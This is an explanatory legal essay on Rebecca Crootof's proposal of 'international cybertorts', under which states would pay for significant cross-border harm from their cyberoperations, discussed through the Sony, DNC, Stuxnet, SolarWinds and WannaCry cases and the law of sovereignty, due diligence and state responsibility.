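# International Cybertorts: Rebecca Crootof's Proposal for State Liability and Its Use for AI Harms

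## Why harmful state hacking often has no legal answer

Rebecca Crootof is a professor at the University of Richmond School of Law in Virginia. She works on technology law, international law and torts, the branch of private law under which people pay for harm they cause to others. According to her faculty profile, *Rebecca Crootof*, she also spent a year as the first visiting scholar for ethical, legal and societal questions at DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2024.

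Crootof (2018) argued in *International Cybertorts* that states escape accountability for most of the harm their hacking does abroad. She proposed a new category, the "international cybertort", which is roughly a cyberoperation that causes significant harm across a border. The state behind one would have to pay for the damage even if it had broken no law, a duty lawyers call state liability. The proposal is meant to fill a gap in existing law, so its appeal depends on whether that gap is real and how large it is.

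### Force, wrongful acts and self-help

International law has no police force, and for most of its history states enforced their rights themselves, often by war. Since 1945, Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter has forbidden states to threaten or use force against one another. The Security Council may still authorise force, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Most lawyers hold that only the more serious uses of force count as armed attacks, so a state can suffer unlawful force and still have no right to fight back. The United States, in a minority, treats nearly any unlawful use of force as an armed attack. Lawyers now generally accept that a cyberoperation can count as an armed attack if its effects match those of a conventional one.

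State responsibility is the main body of law for everything less violent. Its standard statement is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. States accept much of the articles' content as custom, meaning law that binds through general practice, though the articles are not a treaty. Under them, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it at the time. The state must then stop the conduct and make full reparation by restoring the earlier situation where possible, paying compensation for what it cannot restore, and giving "satisfaction", such as an apology, for what money cannot repair.

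Legal attribution is separate from the forensic work of identifying who carried out an attack. The acts of a ministry, an army or an intelligence agency always count as the state's own, even when officials exceed their orders. The acts of proxies are harder to attribute. If a group depends so completely on a state that it is in effect a state organ, the state is responsible for everything the group does. Otherwise the state is responsible only for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) interprets "control" as effective control of the particular operation. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test, which required only overall control of the group. A government that finances a hacking group and helps plan its campaigns, but leaves each operation to the hackers, might be responsible under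 the looser test but not the stricter one.

The stricter test has better support for cyberoperations. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding restatement of how existing law applies to cyberspace, written by a group of international lawyers, adopted it. Austria also adopted it in its 2024 national position. That position appears in *State responsibility*, a collection of official statements kept by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn.

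An injured state has two kinds of peaceful self-help. Retorsions are unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats or cutting off aid, which a state may use at any time. Countermeasures are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending another state's transit rights under a treaty, but that the law excuses because they respond to a prior wrong. A countermeasure must be non-forcible, proportionate and temporary in its effects, and it must aim to bring the wrongdoer back into compliance, not to punish it. On the majority view, a state that takes countermeasures against the wrong culprit has itself committed a wrongful act, even if the mistake was honest.

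### Where the rules run out

Crootof first argues that most harmful cyberoperations fall below the threshold for an armed attack, because they steal, expose or erase data, or interrupt a service, while that threshold depends on physical destruction. The only operation she found that had arguably crossed it was Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 that wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, and experts disagreed about whether it had. Her premise still held in 2022, when Canada stated in its position, included in the CCDCOE collection, that governments had widely interpreted all publicly known malicious cyber activity as falling below the thresholds of force and armed attack.

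Criminal law does not hold states liable for hacking, because it applies to individuals. No court can convict North Korea of computer fraud. The main treaty, the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, had fifty-five parties by September 2017. It requires them to pass domestic laws and help with one another's investigations, but it creates no international crime. Prosecutors can still charge individual hackers. In March 2016, for example, the United States indicted seven Iranians over a campaign of attacks on American banks and said their employers worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Such an indictment publicly identifies a government's involvement, but it does not give the banks a claim against that government.

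That leaves state responsibility. Crootof argues, in her most contestable claim, that states avoid calling such operations unlawful, possibly because condemning a technique as illegal will make it harder for them to use it themselves. After North Korean hackers broke into Sony Pictures' systems in 2014, President Obama called the episode "cyber-vandalism", a term with no meaning in international law.

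Even a government willing to allege a breach would find countermeasures hard to use. Before taking them, it must normally call on the responsible state to stop. Many intrusions are over before anyone discovers them, and it takes more time to identify the culprit with confidence. Hackers also mislead investigators. Those who nearly destroyed the French broadcaster TV5Monde in 2015 posed as a "Cyber Caliphate" linked to the Islamic State, but later evidence pointed to a Russian group. A careful government will therefore wait, but the rules forbid countermeasures meant as punishment, and a response looks more like punishment the later it comes.

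Crootof overstates one limit when she writes that a state may not employ countermeasures after the wrongful act has ceased. Under the Commission's articles, the end of the act rules out countermeasures only if the dispute is also before a court or tribunal that can bind the parties. Countermeasures may aim at reparation as well as cessation, and a state can owe reparation long after its hackers have left the network. In urgent cases, the injured state may also act without first giving notice of its countermeasures and offering to negotiate. The other two obstacles are more serious, namely showing that the operation breached an obligation and showing which state was responsible for it.

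Retorsions remain, and they need no proof of either. Crootof's complaint about them is practical: states have used them and the hacking has continued.

### The Democratic National Committee hack

Her leading example of these difficulties is the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party, one of the two main US parties. By July 2015, the United States had information that the Russian government had access to the DNC's networks. In July 2016, just before the convention that nominated Hillary Clinton for president, WikiLeaks published about 19,000 of the emails, some of which mocked her rival Bernie Sanders. A private security firm linked the theft to Russian state hackers, but the US government did not publicly blame Russia until October 2016.

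The Obama administration responded in late December, after the election. It sanctioned four individuals and five Russian entities, expelled thirty-five suspected intelligence operatives, closed two Russian compounds and published details of Russian hacking methods. Crootof describes this as the strongest public response the United States had made to a cyberoperation, but notes that critics widely dismissed it as too weak to deter the next one. A state may take any of the publicly announced measures without alleging a breach of law. The administration accused Russia of violating "international norms" but did not accuse it of violating international law.

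Stealing and leaking the party's emails might have broken either of two rules of international law. The first bans intervention in another state's affairs and requires coercion, which the ICJ treats as the very essence of the offence. Publishing embarrassing emails may sway voters, but it is hard to say that it forces a state to do anything, and Crootof concludes that it probably fell short. Altering votes inside the voting machines would have counted as coercion. The second rule prohibits violating a state's sovereignty. Some lawyers thought that breaking into computers on American soil was enough to violate it, while others saw ordinary espionage. Crootof reports that the lawyer Ryan Goodman pointed out an odd consequence of the espionage view. If stealing and leaking a party's emails breaks no rule, then a victim state may do the same in return, as a retorsion.

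In July 2018, three months after Crootof's article appeared, US prosecutors brought criminal charges against twelve Russian intelligence officers over the hacking. But the officers were beyond the reach of American courts, and Russia itself was not a defendant.

### Do states avoid the legal label?

The DNC case fits the claim that governments avoid legal language to protect their own freedom of action, but there are other possible explanations. The legal scholars Eric Jensen and Sean Watts, whom Crootof cites as a contrary view, attribute the muted reactions more to doubt about who was responsible than to doubt about the law. A government may also stay quiet to protect an intelligence source or avoid a quarrel.

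In 2018 Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany published eleven case studies of cyberoperations that took place after the first *Tallinn Manual* came out in 2013. They examined what the states involved did and said in each case to judge whether governments were accepting the manual's rules. They could not tell whether states were ready to accept them, and they found uneven interest in making the law more certain. But they also saw that states increasingly needed to respond to attacks together, which might make a shared set of rules more attractive.

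In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had taken background-check data on about 22 million people from its Office of Personnel Management. Officials suspected China, but when Obama was asked about it, he spoke of state and non-state hackers in general and accused nobody. A plausible motive is that the government wanted to keep its options open, since stealing another government's personnel files is classic espionage and the United States also spies. In the Sony and DNC cases, the government named the state it held responsible but still did not call the hacks unlawful, so doubt about the culprit cannot explain that omission.

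The case studies therefore support Crootof's description of what states do, but give weaker support to her suggestion about why, which she offers only as a possibility. Eleven public incidents are also weak evidence of what governments say to each other in private.

Since then, governments have become much more willing to discuss the law in general terms. The CCDCOE has collected statements issued between 2018 and 2024 by states as different as Japan, Brazil, Russia and Costa Rica, and by the African Union on behalf of its members. They agree that the ordinary law of state responsibility applies to cyberoperations. Estonia went further in 2019, declaring that an operation that violates international law "needs to be called out".

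States that agree on the framework still disagree about how to apply it. Denmark holds that a state which publicly blames another has no legal duty to share its evidence. Russia wants a binding rule that accusers must substantiate their charges, and the African Union places the burden of proof on the state making the claim. States can also invoke international law without taking a legal position on a particular hack. When Britain and the Netherlands accused Russian military intelligence in October 2018 of a string of operations, including one against the world's chemical weapons watchdog, they invoked international law in broad terms and did not specify which operations had broken it. The claim that states avoid legal labels is now true only in a narrower sense, since states readily say that hacking can be unlawful but are much slower to say which rule a given hack broke.

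### The dispute over sovereignty

Much of that hesitation comes from the unsettled question of whether sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyberoperation can break. Schmitt and Vihul (2017) explain in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* that hostile operations seldom reach the thresholds for force or intervention, so in the vast majority of cases a victim could allege only a violation of sovereignty. Without such a rule, most state hacking would break none of these general prohibitions, and the victim could not respond to it with countermeasures.

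Gary Corn and Robert Taylor, a serving and a former lawyer at the US Department of Defense, had argued that sovereignty is a background principle from which more specific prohibitions derive, such as the one on intervention, and is not a rule in itself. Schmitt and Vihul, who directed and edited the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* and so were defending their own text, replied by citing ICJ decisions. The court found that Britain violated Albania's sovereignty when its ships swept mines in Albanian waters in 1946, but it did not find an unlawful use of force or an intervention. It reached the same result when Nicaragua dug channels and stationed troops on Costa Rican territory. If sovereignty were only a principle, those findings would have had no legal basis. This seems the better reading of the cases, although both concern people physically present on foreign territory, and applying them to remote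 hacking requires an analogy.

Schmitt and Vihul also suggest why some states hesitated to accept a sovereignty rule. Without one, a government has more latitude for its own operations, and these states appeared to value that latitude more than the protection they would lose. Crootof, writing for a different purpose, proposed the same motive.

By 2024 most of the states that had taken a public position accepted sovereignty as a rule that cyberoperations can violate. In statements collected by the CCDCOE, Japan says that a cyberoperation that violates sovereignty is wrongful, and the African Union refers to an obligation to respect territorial sovereignty. The United Kingdom is the clearest dissenter. Its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in May 2018 that current international law contains no such rule for cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention, and later British statements have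 maintained that position.

Even if sovereignty is a binding rule, it is not always clear which cyber operations violate it. The *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed that an operation does so if it causes physical damage, forces the victim to replace hardware, or interferes with inherently governmental functions such as holding elections or collecting taxes. They disagreed about milder disruption. In Schmitt and Vihul's view, remote spying is not in itself a violation, though its method or effects can make it one.

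On this reading, the Sony hack, which ruined thousands of computers, violated American sovereignty if North Korea was behind it. The United States could have demanded full reparation under existing law but chose not to. The DNC hack, however, took data from a private organisation and broke nothing, so even a government that fully accepts the sovereignty rule could not be confident it had a claim.

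## What counts as an international cybertort

Crootof defines an international cybertort as an act that "employs, infects, or undermines the internet, a computer system ..." and causes significant harm in another country. Malware infects a computer, and a flood of fake requests undermines a website by making it unreachable. The wording is broad enough to also include logging in with a stolen password, which "employs" a system.

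Crootof does not spell out when harm counts as transboundary, but the International Law Commission had already done so. Its text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), covers harm in any place that another state governs or controls, even if the two states do not share a border. The Commission counted only harm to persons, property or the environment, while Crootof also counts economic loss and damage to reputation, which make up much of the harm that hackers do.

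The culprit need not be a state. In *Transnational Cyber Offenses*, Perloff-Giles recounts the case of Onel de Guzman, a student in the Philippines whose "Love Bug" virus spread by email in May 2000 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Philippine prosecutors had to drop their case because hacking was not yet a crime there. The virus would fit Crootof's definition even though no government was behind it and local law did not forbid it, but meeting the definition does not settle whether any state should pay for such an act.

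### Harm without intent or illegality

The definition does not require proof that anyone meant to cause harm. Crootof considers a state's intent a difficult question, and the victim of a hack often cannot tell what the intruder intended. She imagines spying malware that malfunctions and damages the system it was meant to monitor. The victim might never learn whether the damage was accidental or deliberate, but it could still call the result a cybertort.

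The act does not have to be unlawful either. Crootof compares hacking to driving a car or using dynamite, which are legal but can leave the user liable when someone gets hurt. The comparison does not show when a lawful act creates liability. Under the tort law of most American states, a driver is generally liable only for carelessness, while someone who blasts with dynamite is liable however careful they were. The comparison also suits accidents better than attacks, because drivers and blasters cause harm as a by-product of doing something useful, whereas many state hackers intend the harm.

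### Crime, war and espionage

Other writers had called operations like the Sony hack "below the threshold" or "low-intensity". Crootof objects that these terms define an operation by how it falls short of war, which hides the kind of harm it does. She distinguishes her category from the two older ones by what each requires and which law governs it.

| Category | What it requires | Governing law | Crootof's example |
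|---|---|---|---|
| International cybertort | Significant harm across a border, by means of a computer or network | State liability | The Sony hack |
| Transnational cybercrime | A breach of criminal law, by means of a computer | Domestic and international criminal law | Ukrainian hackers who obtained unpublished press releases for Wall Street traders |
| Cyberwarfare | A political or security purpose, and either destruction on the scale of an armed attack or use within an armed conflict | The law on resorting to force and the law of armed conflict | Possibly Stuxnet; US operations against the Islamic State |

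One operation can belong to several categories, so cybertorts are not just the operations that the law of armed conflict fails to cover. For example, American prosecutors could charge the individuals who hacked Sony with a crime while the US government sought money from North Korea for the same acts.

Crootof tentatively allows that the concept might also apply during a war. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, but most of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought data is not an "object" because it is intangible. On that view, an army could sometimes lawfully delete civilian records. A minority replied that even social security and tax records might then lose protection. Crootof agrees with the minority, but points out that a state might be liable for destroying the data whichever side is right.

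Espionage overlaps with cybertorts in another way. Crootof defines cyberespionage as gathering confidential information from computers for political or military purposes. Spies normally try to leave their target undamaged and unaware, so the harm tends to appear only after someone discovers the spying.

### Sony and Stuxnet

In 2014, hackers calling themselves the Guardians of Peace attacked Sony Pictures. Sony had refused to cancel *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits journalists to kill the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un. The hackers published unreleased films, executives' emails and employees' medical information, and destroyed 3,000 computers and 800 servers. By February 2015, Sony estimated it had spent $15 million on investigation and repairs.

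Crootof also cites estimates of $80 million in direct damage and $120 million in indirect damage, such as leaked trade secrets and lost revenue. These figures deserve less weight because they come from a December 2014 press report, published weeks before Sony gave its own figure. The report's headline also attributed the expected $200 million loss to both the hack and the film's cancellation, so a tribunal would have to work out how much each one caused.

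Even at $15 million, the Sony hack easily fits the definition. It is weaker evidence that a new category is needed, because the ruined machines probably already gave the United States a claim for violation of its sovereignty. Classing the hack as an international cybertort would have allowed the United States to seek payment without alleging a breach of law. A White House spokesman came close to doing so at the time, when he said that North Korea could admit its guilt and compensate Sony.

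Stuxnet caused a more familiar kind of harm, physical damage to Iran's centrifuges. Crootof thinks Iran has a credible case that this was a cybertort. It might also be a crime if private hackers wrote the malware, or arguably cyberwarfare if a state was behind it. Perloff-Giles notes that many people suspect the United States and Israel, though neither has officially accepted responsibility. The United States might thus have been a defendant over Stuxnet as well as a claimant over Sony. Calling Stuxnet a cybertort would let Iran seek compensation for its centrifuges without first settling whether it had suffered an armed attack.

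### When spying becomes a cybertort

The theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management is harder to classify. The intruders copied files, including those of 4.2 million federal employees, but apparently damaged nothing. One estimate still put the cost to American taxpayers at $350 million. China's government called the theft an ordinary crime and denied any state role.

Crootof argues that spying can be a cybertort, but only once someone detects or publicises it, because discovery usually forces the victim to make expensive repairs. She describes how Chinese hackers broke into computers at the *New York Times* after the newspaper investigated the wealth of relatives of China's prime minister. The hackers seemed to want the names of sources. The newspaper had to hire a security firm, build new defences and replace every compromised computer.

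This means, oddly, that a spy whom nobody ever catches commits no cybertort, however valuable the stolen secrets are, and that the size of a claim depends partly on how the victim reacts. When hackers sabotaged the broadcaster TV5Monde in 2015, the attack cost the company €5 million that year, and the company has since spent more than €3 million a year on new protections. Some of that money went to repairing the damage, but some may have paid for security the company needed anyway. Crootof does not say whether both kinds of spending should count as harm.

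If clean-up costs count in full, much of the spying that is discovered becomes compensable. Crootof comes close to accepting this, writing that the harms of discovered or publicised operations are "usually significant", and she presents it as an advantage. A country can arrest a foreign spy on its soil, but online spies take far more information at far less personal risk, and liability would restore some of the deterrent. How much spying it would cover depends on the threshold. Crootof cites average costs of between a few hundred thousand dollars and $3 million for a hospital records breach, and $2 million to $6 million for a breach at a retailer. A $1 million threshold would therefore cover many routine intrusions, while a $10 million threshold would exclude most of them but still cover the personnel-records theft.

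The SolarWinds hack, which became public in late 2020, suggests why a victim might want such a claim. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Eye on the Spy* (2021), hackers put malware into Orion, a product of the US technology company SolarWinds. The company unwittingly sent customers software updates containing the malware, which opened a back door into their networks. The United States and other governments formally blamed Russia in 2021, but the US government did not call the hack illegal. Eichensehr (2022), in *Not Illegal*, argues that the hack probably was not illegal, while Coco, Dias and van Benthem (2022), in *Illegal*, take the opposite view.

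Part of the disagreement over such cases is whether spying must do damage to violate sovereignty. Völkerrechtsblog reports that most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought remote intrusion into another state's systems was not enough on its own. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues in reply that the general rule on sovereignty has never required harmful effects, and that the stated views of governments, including the African Union's, do not support an exception for espionage. A cybertort claim would avoid this dispute because the victim would only have to show the harm the intrusion caused.

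Other countries could make the same claim against the United States. Just Security's *Russia's SolarWinds Operation and International Law* quotes the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith as saying that the US government "hacks foreign government networks on a huge scale every day". A government that does this has a reason to want a high threshold, or no rule at all.

### How much harm is significant?

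Crootof leaves open whether the threshold for harm should be a thousand dollars, a million or ten million, and whether it should vary with the victim's wealth. The International Law Commission's later work on hazardous activities gives only a rough guide. It describes "significant" harm as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial.

Crootof would let a "jury" of the world's states decide what counts as an international cybertort. Victim states would choose which injuries to absorb and which to contest, and other governments' reactions would gradually produce a standard. She regards the vagueness of this standard as a strength, because a fixed rule might not survive changes in technology. The vagueness would also leave states some freedom to experiment in cyberspace without owing money for every minor intrusion.

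Vague standards work tolerably well in domestic tort law because courts decide many cases in public. There would be far fewer public cases between states. Crootof argues later in the article that customary law on cyberoperations is unlikely to develop soon because states mostly hide what they do in cyberspace. Her jury would face the same shortage of evidence. She would prefer a specialised tribunal, which could build up a body of decisions. But until it had done so, a government planning an operation could not tell whether it would have to pay, which would weaken the deterrent.

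The threshold matters more because the rest of the definition excludes so little. Read literally, it does not require hacking. If a state broadcaster published an accurate report about a foreign bank on its website and the bank collapsed as a result, the broadcaster would have employed the internet and caused significant harm abroad. Crootof surely has intrusions and disruptive attacks in mind, since she writes about "cyberoperations" throughout. But she also quotes the legal scholar Beatrice Walton's warning that too broad a definition of sovereignty would cover the ordinary effects that one country's telecommunications or monetary policy has on another. Crootof's own definition has the same problem, and requiring unauthorised access or disruption would remove much of it.

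Political harm is the hardest kind to classify. Crootof asks whether election interference should count as an international cybertort, but does not decide. Including it would not be a large extension of tort law, since domestic tort law already compensates emotional and reputational injuries. In 2015 the US Department of Defense listed serious damage to American foreign policy among the possible "significant consequences" of a cyberattack, alongside deaths and economic loss.

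Political harm is hard to value in money. Crootof separates the Democratic National Committee's expenses after it was hacked from the political harm, which she calls "impossible to calculate". If only financial losses counted, an operation that swung an election but caused little such loss might not qualify, while the theft of a shop's customer records might. Counting lost public trust would correct this, but it would also let governments demand money for critical journalism from abroad. Crootof says only that even hacking to alter votes might be a cybertort if it caused significant harm. She is much surer that it would be unlawful interference, so existing law already deals better with that case.

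### A narrower alternative

In the same year, Perloff-Giles defined a much narrower category, "transnational cyber offenses." These must be deliberate, meaning that someone acts wilfully and could reasonably foresee harm. They must also involve more than one country and exploit the internet's networked design to do harm that has no equivalent in the physical world. Her main examples are malware that spreads from machine to machine and attacks that use thousands of hijacked computers to overwhelm a target. In the 2007 attacks on Estonian websites, the hijacked computers were in as many as 178 countries.

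Crootof excludes offences by one perpetrator against one victim that "merely employ digital tools", such as industrial espionage and the sabotage of another country's nuclear controllers. She leaves Stuxnet to the law of war, partly because the Iranian plant's computers were not connected to the public internet and the attack did not cause the wide ripple effects she has in mind. By the same reasoning, the Sony hack and the personnel-records theft would probably fall outside her category.

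Crootof's approach avoids most of the difficulty over spying and does not depend on a threshold of harm. But the test of physical equivalence is hard to apply. For example, she counts ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, even though a thief could do something similar by stealing a hospital's paper records and demanding a ransom for them.

The two categories also serve different purposes. Perloff-Giles wants to reach offenders, typically private individuals or groups, when no single country's courts can deal with them. Crootof wants governments to pay for the damage they do, and governments often attack a single target. A definition that excluded such attacks would miss most of the cases that prompted her proposal.

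## How state liability would work, and the objections to it

Before Crootof's proposal, international lawyers had debated for decades whether a state should pay for harm it lawfully causes abroad, mostly in connection with pollution. She credits Beatrice Walton, then a student at Yale Law School, with the first scholarly attempt to define state liability and apply it to cyberoperations. Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) argues that customary law already obliges states to prevent and redress serious cross-border harm, and that this duty covers state hacking too minor to count as force or intervention.

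### From smelter fumes to satellites

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the United States sought damages from Canada because sulphur dioxide from a Canadian smelter had drifted over the border. The tribunal declared in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The ICJ reasoned similarly in the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about mines that had damaged British warships in Albanian waters. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned approaching ships. The court based this duty partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

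Both rulings support a duty to prevent harm, but they give less support to a duty to pay for harm caused by lawful conduct. Albania lost Corfu Channel because it broke an obligation, which is ordinary state responsibility. Walton argues that in both cases the harm became wrongful only once the state had failed to put it right. That reading fits Corfu Channel poorly, since the court faulted Albania for failing to give warning before the explosions.

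The clearest precedent is the 1972 Space Liability Convention. It makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects do on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim need not prove fault. The launching state can avoid liability only if the claimant's own gross negligence or deliberate act wholly or partly caused the damage. Canada relied on absolute liability as a "general principle" in its claim against the Soviet Union over the satellite Cosmos 954. But the treaty covers only space objects, and other treaties usually make someone other than the state pay. The 1969 convention on oil pollution, for example, makes shipowners liable.

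In 1977 the UN General Assembly asked the International Law Commission to study harm from acts that international law does not prohibit. The Commission eventually limited the project to environmental matters because it found too little consistent state practice elsewhere. Its 2001 articles require states to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or at least minimise the risk. This is a duty to make an effort and does not guarantee a result. Its 2006 principles deal with who bears the loss and focus on the operator of the hazardous activity. Neither text requires a state to pay for whatever harm its lawful acts cause.

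Crootof accepts that state liability has developed mainly in environmental law, but denies that it belongs only there. She argues that states had seldom caused significant cross-border harm in other ways, and that Corfu Channel was about weapons. Walton adds examples from state practice. In 1968 Switzerland accepted liability after its artillery mistakenly fired shells into Liechtenstein, and in 1955 the United States agreed to pay Japan for injuries and fishing industry losses caused by American nuclear tests. The American payment is weaker evidence of a legal duty than it looks, because states often pay *ex gratia*, meaning as a favour, to avoid admitting that they owed anything.

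Crootof also notes in a footnote that Robert Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's study, wrote in 1983 that state practice on physical uses of territory could not be the basis for rules on economic harm. Much of the damage from hacking is economic. The French lawyer Alain Pellet, whom Walton cites against her own position, concluded that customary law supports no such liability outside the environmental field. The precedents are therefore good analogies for a new rule, but they do not show that states already owe money for lawful hacking.

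### Three possible duties

A claim for compensation needs an underlying duty, and Crootof sets out three that states might have: a duty not to cause transboundary harm, a duty to prevent others from causing it, or only a duty to compensate for it afterwards. The choice among them can greatly affect liability, as the WannaCry attack shows.

In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware crippled 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries, forced British hospitals to turn patients away and froze machines at Russia's Interior Ministry. The attackers used EternalBlue, a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Investigators soon found links to North Korea, including a control server that hackers had also used against Sony in 2014. The United States and Britain publicly blamed North Korea that December.

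Assuming that WannaCry caused significant harm in each country that claimed, the three duties would work out roughly as follows.

| Duty | North Korea | United States | Countries whose infected computers spread WannaCry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to cause harm | Owes compensation if the hackers worked for it | Probably owes nothing, because it did not release WannaCry | Owe nothing |
| To prevent harm | Owes compensation even for private hackers, if it failed to take reasonable steps against them | Might owe compensation for losing the tool or doing too little after the leak | Might owe compensation if the duty is strong enough to require monitoring |
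| To compensate for harm | Owes compensation, whether or not the attack was lawful | Owes nothing, unless the duty also covers carelessness | Owe nothing, unless the duty also covers carelessness |

North Korea would owe the same money under the first and last rows if its own hackers were to blame, but the attack's legal status would differ. A true prohibition on causing harm would make WannaCry an internationally wrongful act, and the case would fall under state responsibility. Quentin-Baxter likewise observed that the Commission's project would not need to be a separate topic if all transboundary harm were wrongful. Under a duty only to compensate, a state may do anything the other rules of international law allow, provided it pays for the damage.

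Crootof expects states to prefer the duty to compensate, because it would leave them the most freedom. The duty also fits the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that states may do whatever international law does not forbid. Governments that want to keep hacking have reason to support that principle, though some judges and scholars now think it gives states too much freedom.

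### The dispute over due diligence

The duty to prevent harm is one of due diligence, which means a state must take reasonable steps against harm coming from its territory. Crootof worries that if governments had to stop every attack that passed through their networks, they would have a reason to monitor and control the whole internet, which China and Russia favour and Western governments have resisted. A weaker duty would require only feasible measures against harm a state knew about, and would not require it to monitor networks.

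It is unclear whether even the weak version binds states. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* experts thought it did, but a UN group of government experts included something similar in its 2015 report only as a voluntary norm. In *Cyber Due Diligence*, Coco and de Souza Dias (2021) counted at least four states that had expressed doubts about such a rule: Argentina, Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Coco and de Souza Dias argue that the dispute over the label matters less than it seems, because states already have several separate duties to protect others from harm, including under human rights law, and these apply online unless a rule says otherwise. A victim state would then not have to prove that a special cyber rule exists, though it would still have to find an existing duty that fitted its case.

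Walton treats due diligence as a standard of care rather than a duty. Courts would use it to decide how hard a state must try to fulfil another duty, which for Walton is the duty to prevent and redress transboundary harm. She would hold a state absolutely liable for its own attacks, but liable for private hackers on its territory only if it had failed to act diligently. Crootof lists due diligence as a possible duty in its own right and mentions Walton's view as an alternative. If it is a duty, a government that ignores hackers on its territory may commit a wrongful act at once, and the victim may take countermeasures. On Walton's view, the victim must first ask for compensation.

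Crootof suggests that the reaction to WannaCry might count as state practice supporting a duty of due diligence because, she says, China blamed the United States for the attack. But she misreads the *New York Times* report she cites, which says that experts and Chinese social media users blamed the United States. Its headline says that China "stays mute". The *Tallinn Manual* rule would not clearly cover the American role anyway, because it applies when hackers use a state's territory or infrastructure under its control, and a tool stolen from the United States is neither.

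### Causation, fault and the victim's own security

State responsibility requires an act to be attributable to the state, meaning that it is legally the state's own, whereas liability would require the state to have caused the harm. Crootof expects the causation test to be easier to meet when private hackers are involved. She quotes the legal scholar Sompong Sucharitkul, who would include harm from activities over which a state "has or should have direct or indirect control". If North Korea had sheltered and paid the WannaCry hackers without directing the attack, the attack might not be attributable to North Korea, but the country might still be liable.

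Even with the change, a victim would still have to identify the hackers and connect them to a government. The change would also bring in defendants who seem remote from the attack. WannaCry could not have spread as it did without the NSA's tool, and the agency should have had control of the tool. But two other groups later made deliberate choices, one to publish the tool and the other to build ransomware with it. Domestic courts often decide such cases by asking whether the later crime was foreseeable. Crootof says only that causation will depend on the facts.

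Crootof borrows another scenario from Jensen and Watts, in which one state attacks another through a third state's networks and the victim can trace the attack only to the third state. If states had a due diligence duty, the victim could ask the third state to stop the attack, and act against that state if it did nothing. Jensen and Watts warn that this would lead to more countermeasures, often against states that did not launch the attack. Crootof thinks demanding money would be safer, but she admits that the real attacker would still get away with it.

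Crootof would apply strict liability to harm a state intends and to ultrahazardous activities, meaning those whose risks a state cannot foresee or cannot prevent even with due care. Calling liability for intended harm "strict" is odd, since intent is already a kind of fault. In practice, strict liability would mean that North Korea could not defend itself by showing that it took care to spare particular countries. Walton reaches the same result through a domestic tort rule that makes someone who aims a blow at one person and hits another liable to both.

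Crootof leaves open whether states should be strictly liable for unintended harm from lawful activity or liable only for negligence. Strict liability would be simpler to apply, while a negligence standard would be fairer to activities that benefit society. If stockpiling powerful hacking tools is ultrahazardous, the United States would be liable for WannaCry however well it guarded them. Otherwise a claimant would have to show that the NSA was careless in losing the tool or in responding to the leak. Walton classes state cyberattacks as abnormally dangerous because malware can spread far beyond its target, but she does not extend this to tools that a state merely stores.

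Finally, the victim's own conduct could reduce the award. Crootof takes this idea from the legal scholar Oren Gross, who proposed that states with poor cybersecurity should bear part of their losses. Two months before WannaCry struck, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw that EternalBlue exploited, so North Korea could argue that many victims had failed to protect themselves. The argument is stronger against a rich government that ignored warnings than against a poor one that could not afford newer machines. It also seems less persuasive when the attacker meant to do harm, since a burglar does not usually owe less because the door was unlocked.

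### Who would decide

A victim state could demand payment immediately, without any new treaty or court. Crootof prefers an independent institution, because a government that judges its own case is likely to favour itself. The institution would employ technical experts to investigate attacks. States might also let it rule on liability, order payment, award punitive damages and decide which countermeasures a victim could take.

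The ICJ lacks the technical expertise and, in most cases, the jurisdiction to hear cybertort claims. It can hear a dispute only if both states consent, and when Crootof wrote, only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them. The accused state also often holds the crucial evidence, a problem that a new institution would share. The ICJ dealt with this in Corfu Channel by allowing Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that no reasonable doubt remained. For WannaCry, investigators would want North Korean server records and the NSA's account of the leak, but would probably get neither.

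Crootof's precedents include the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, the UN Compensation Commission and the World Trade Organization. They show that states can create such bodies, but under conditions that seldom exist in hacking cases. The Compensation Commission handled claims for losses from Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, after Iraq had lost the war and the Security Council had declared it liable. The Claims Tribunal dealt with disputes between two named states. The Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and does not award damages.

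Crootof thinks a comprehensive cybersecurity treaty is unlikely because states disagree about what to prohibit and would not benefit equally. This is also a problem for the institution she proposes, because a tribunal with binding powers would need the consent of the same states. She replies that governments that distrust the ICJ might still accept a specialised body with limited jurisdiction. That is plausible for states that expect to be victims more often than culprits, but North Korea has little reason to join.

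### States that will not pay, and states that can afford to

Crootof concedes that North Korea would probably not have compensated Sony. She replies that people who win domestic tort cases also often face defendants with no money, and nobody concludes that tort law is useless. A victim state could still name the act as a cybertort and shame the culprit for not paying. But the United States had already publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony hack and imposed sanctions, so the new label would add little against a government so isolated.

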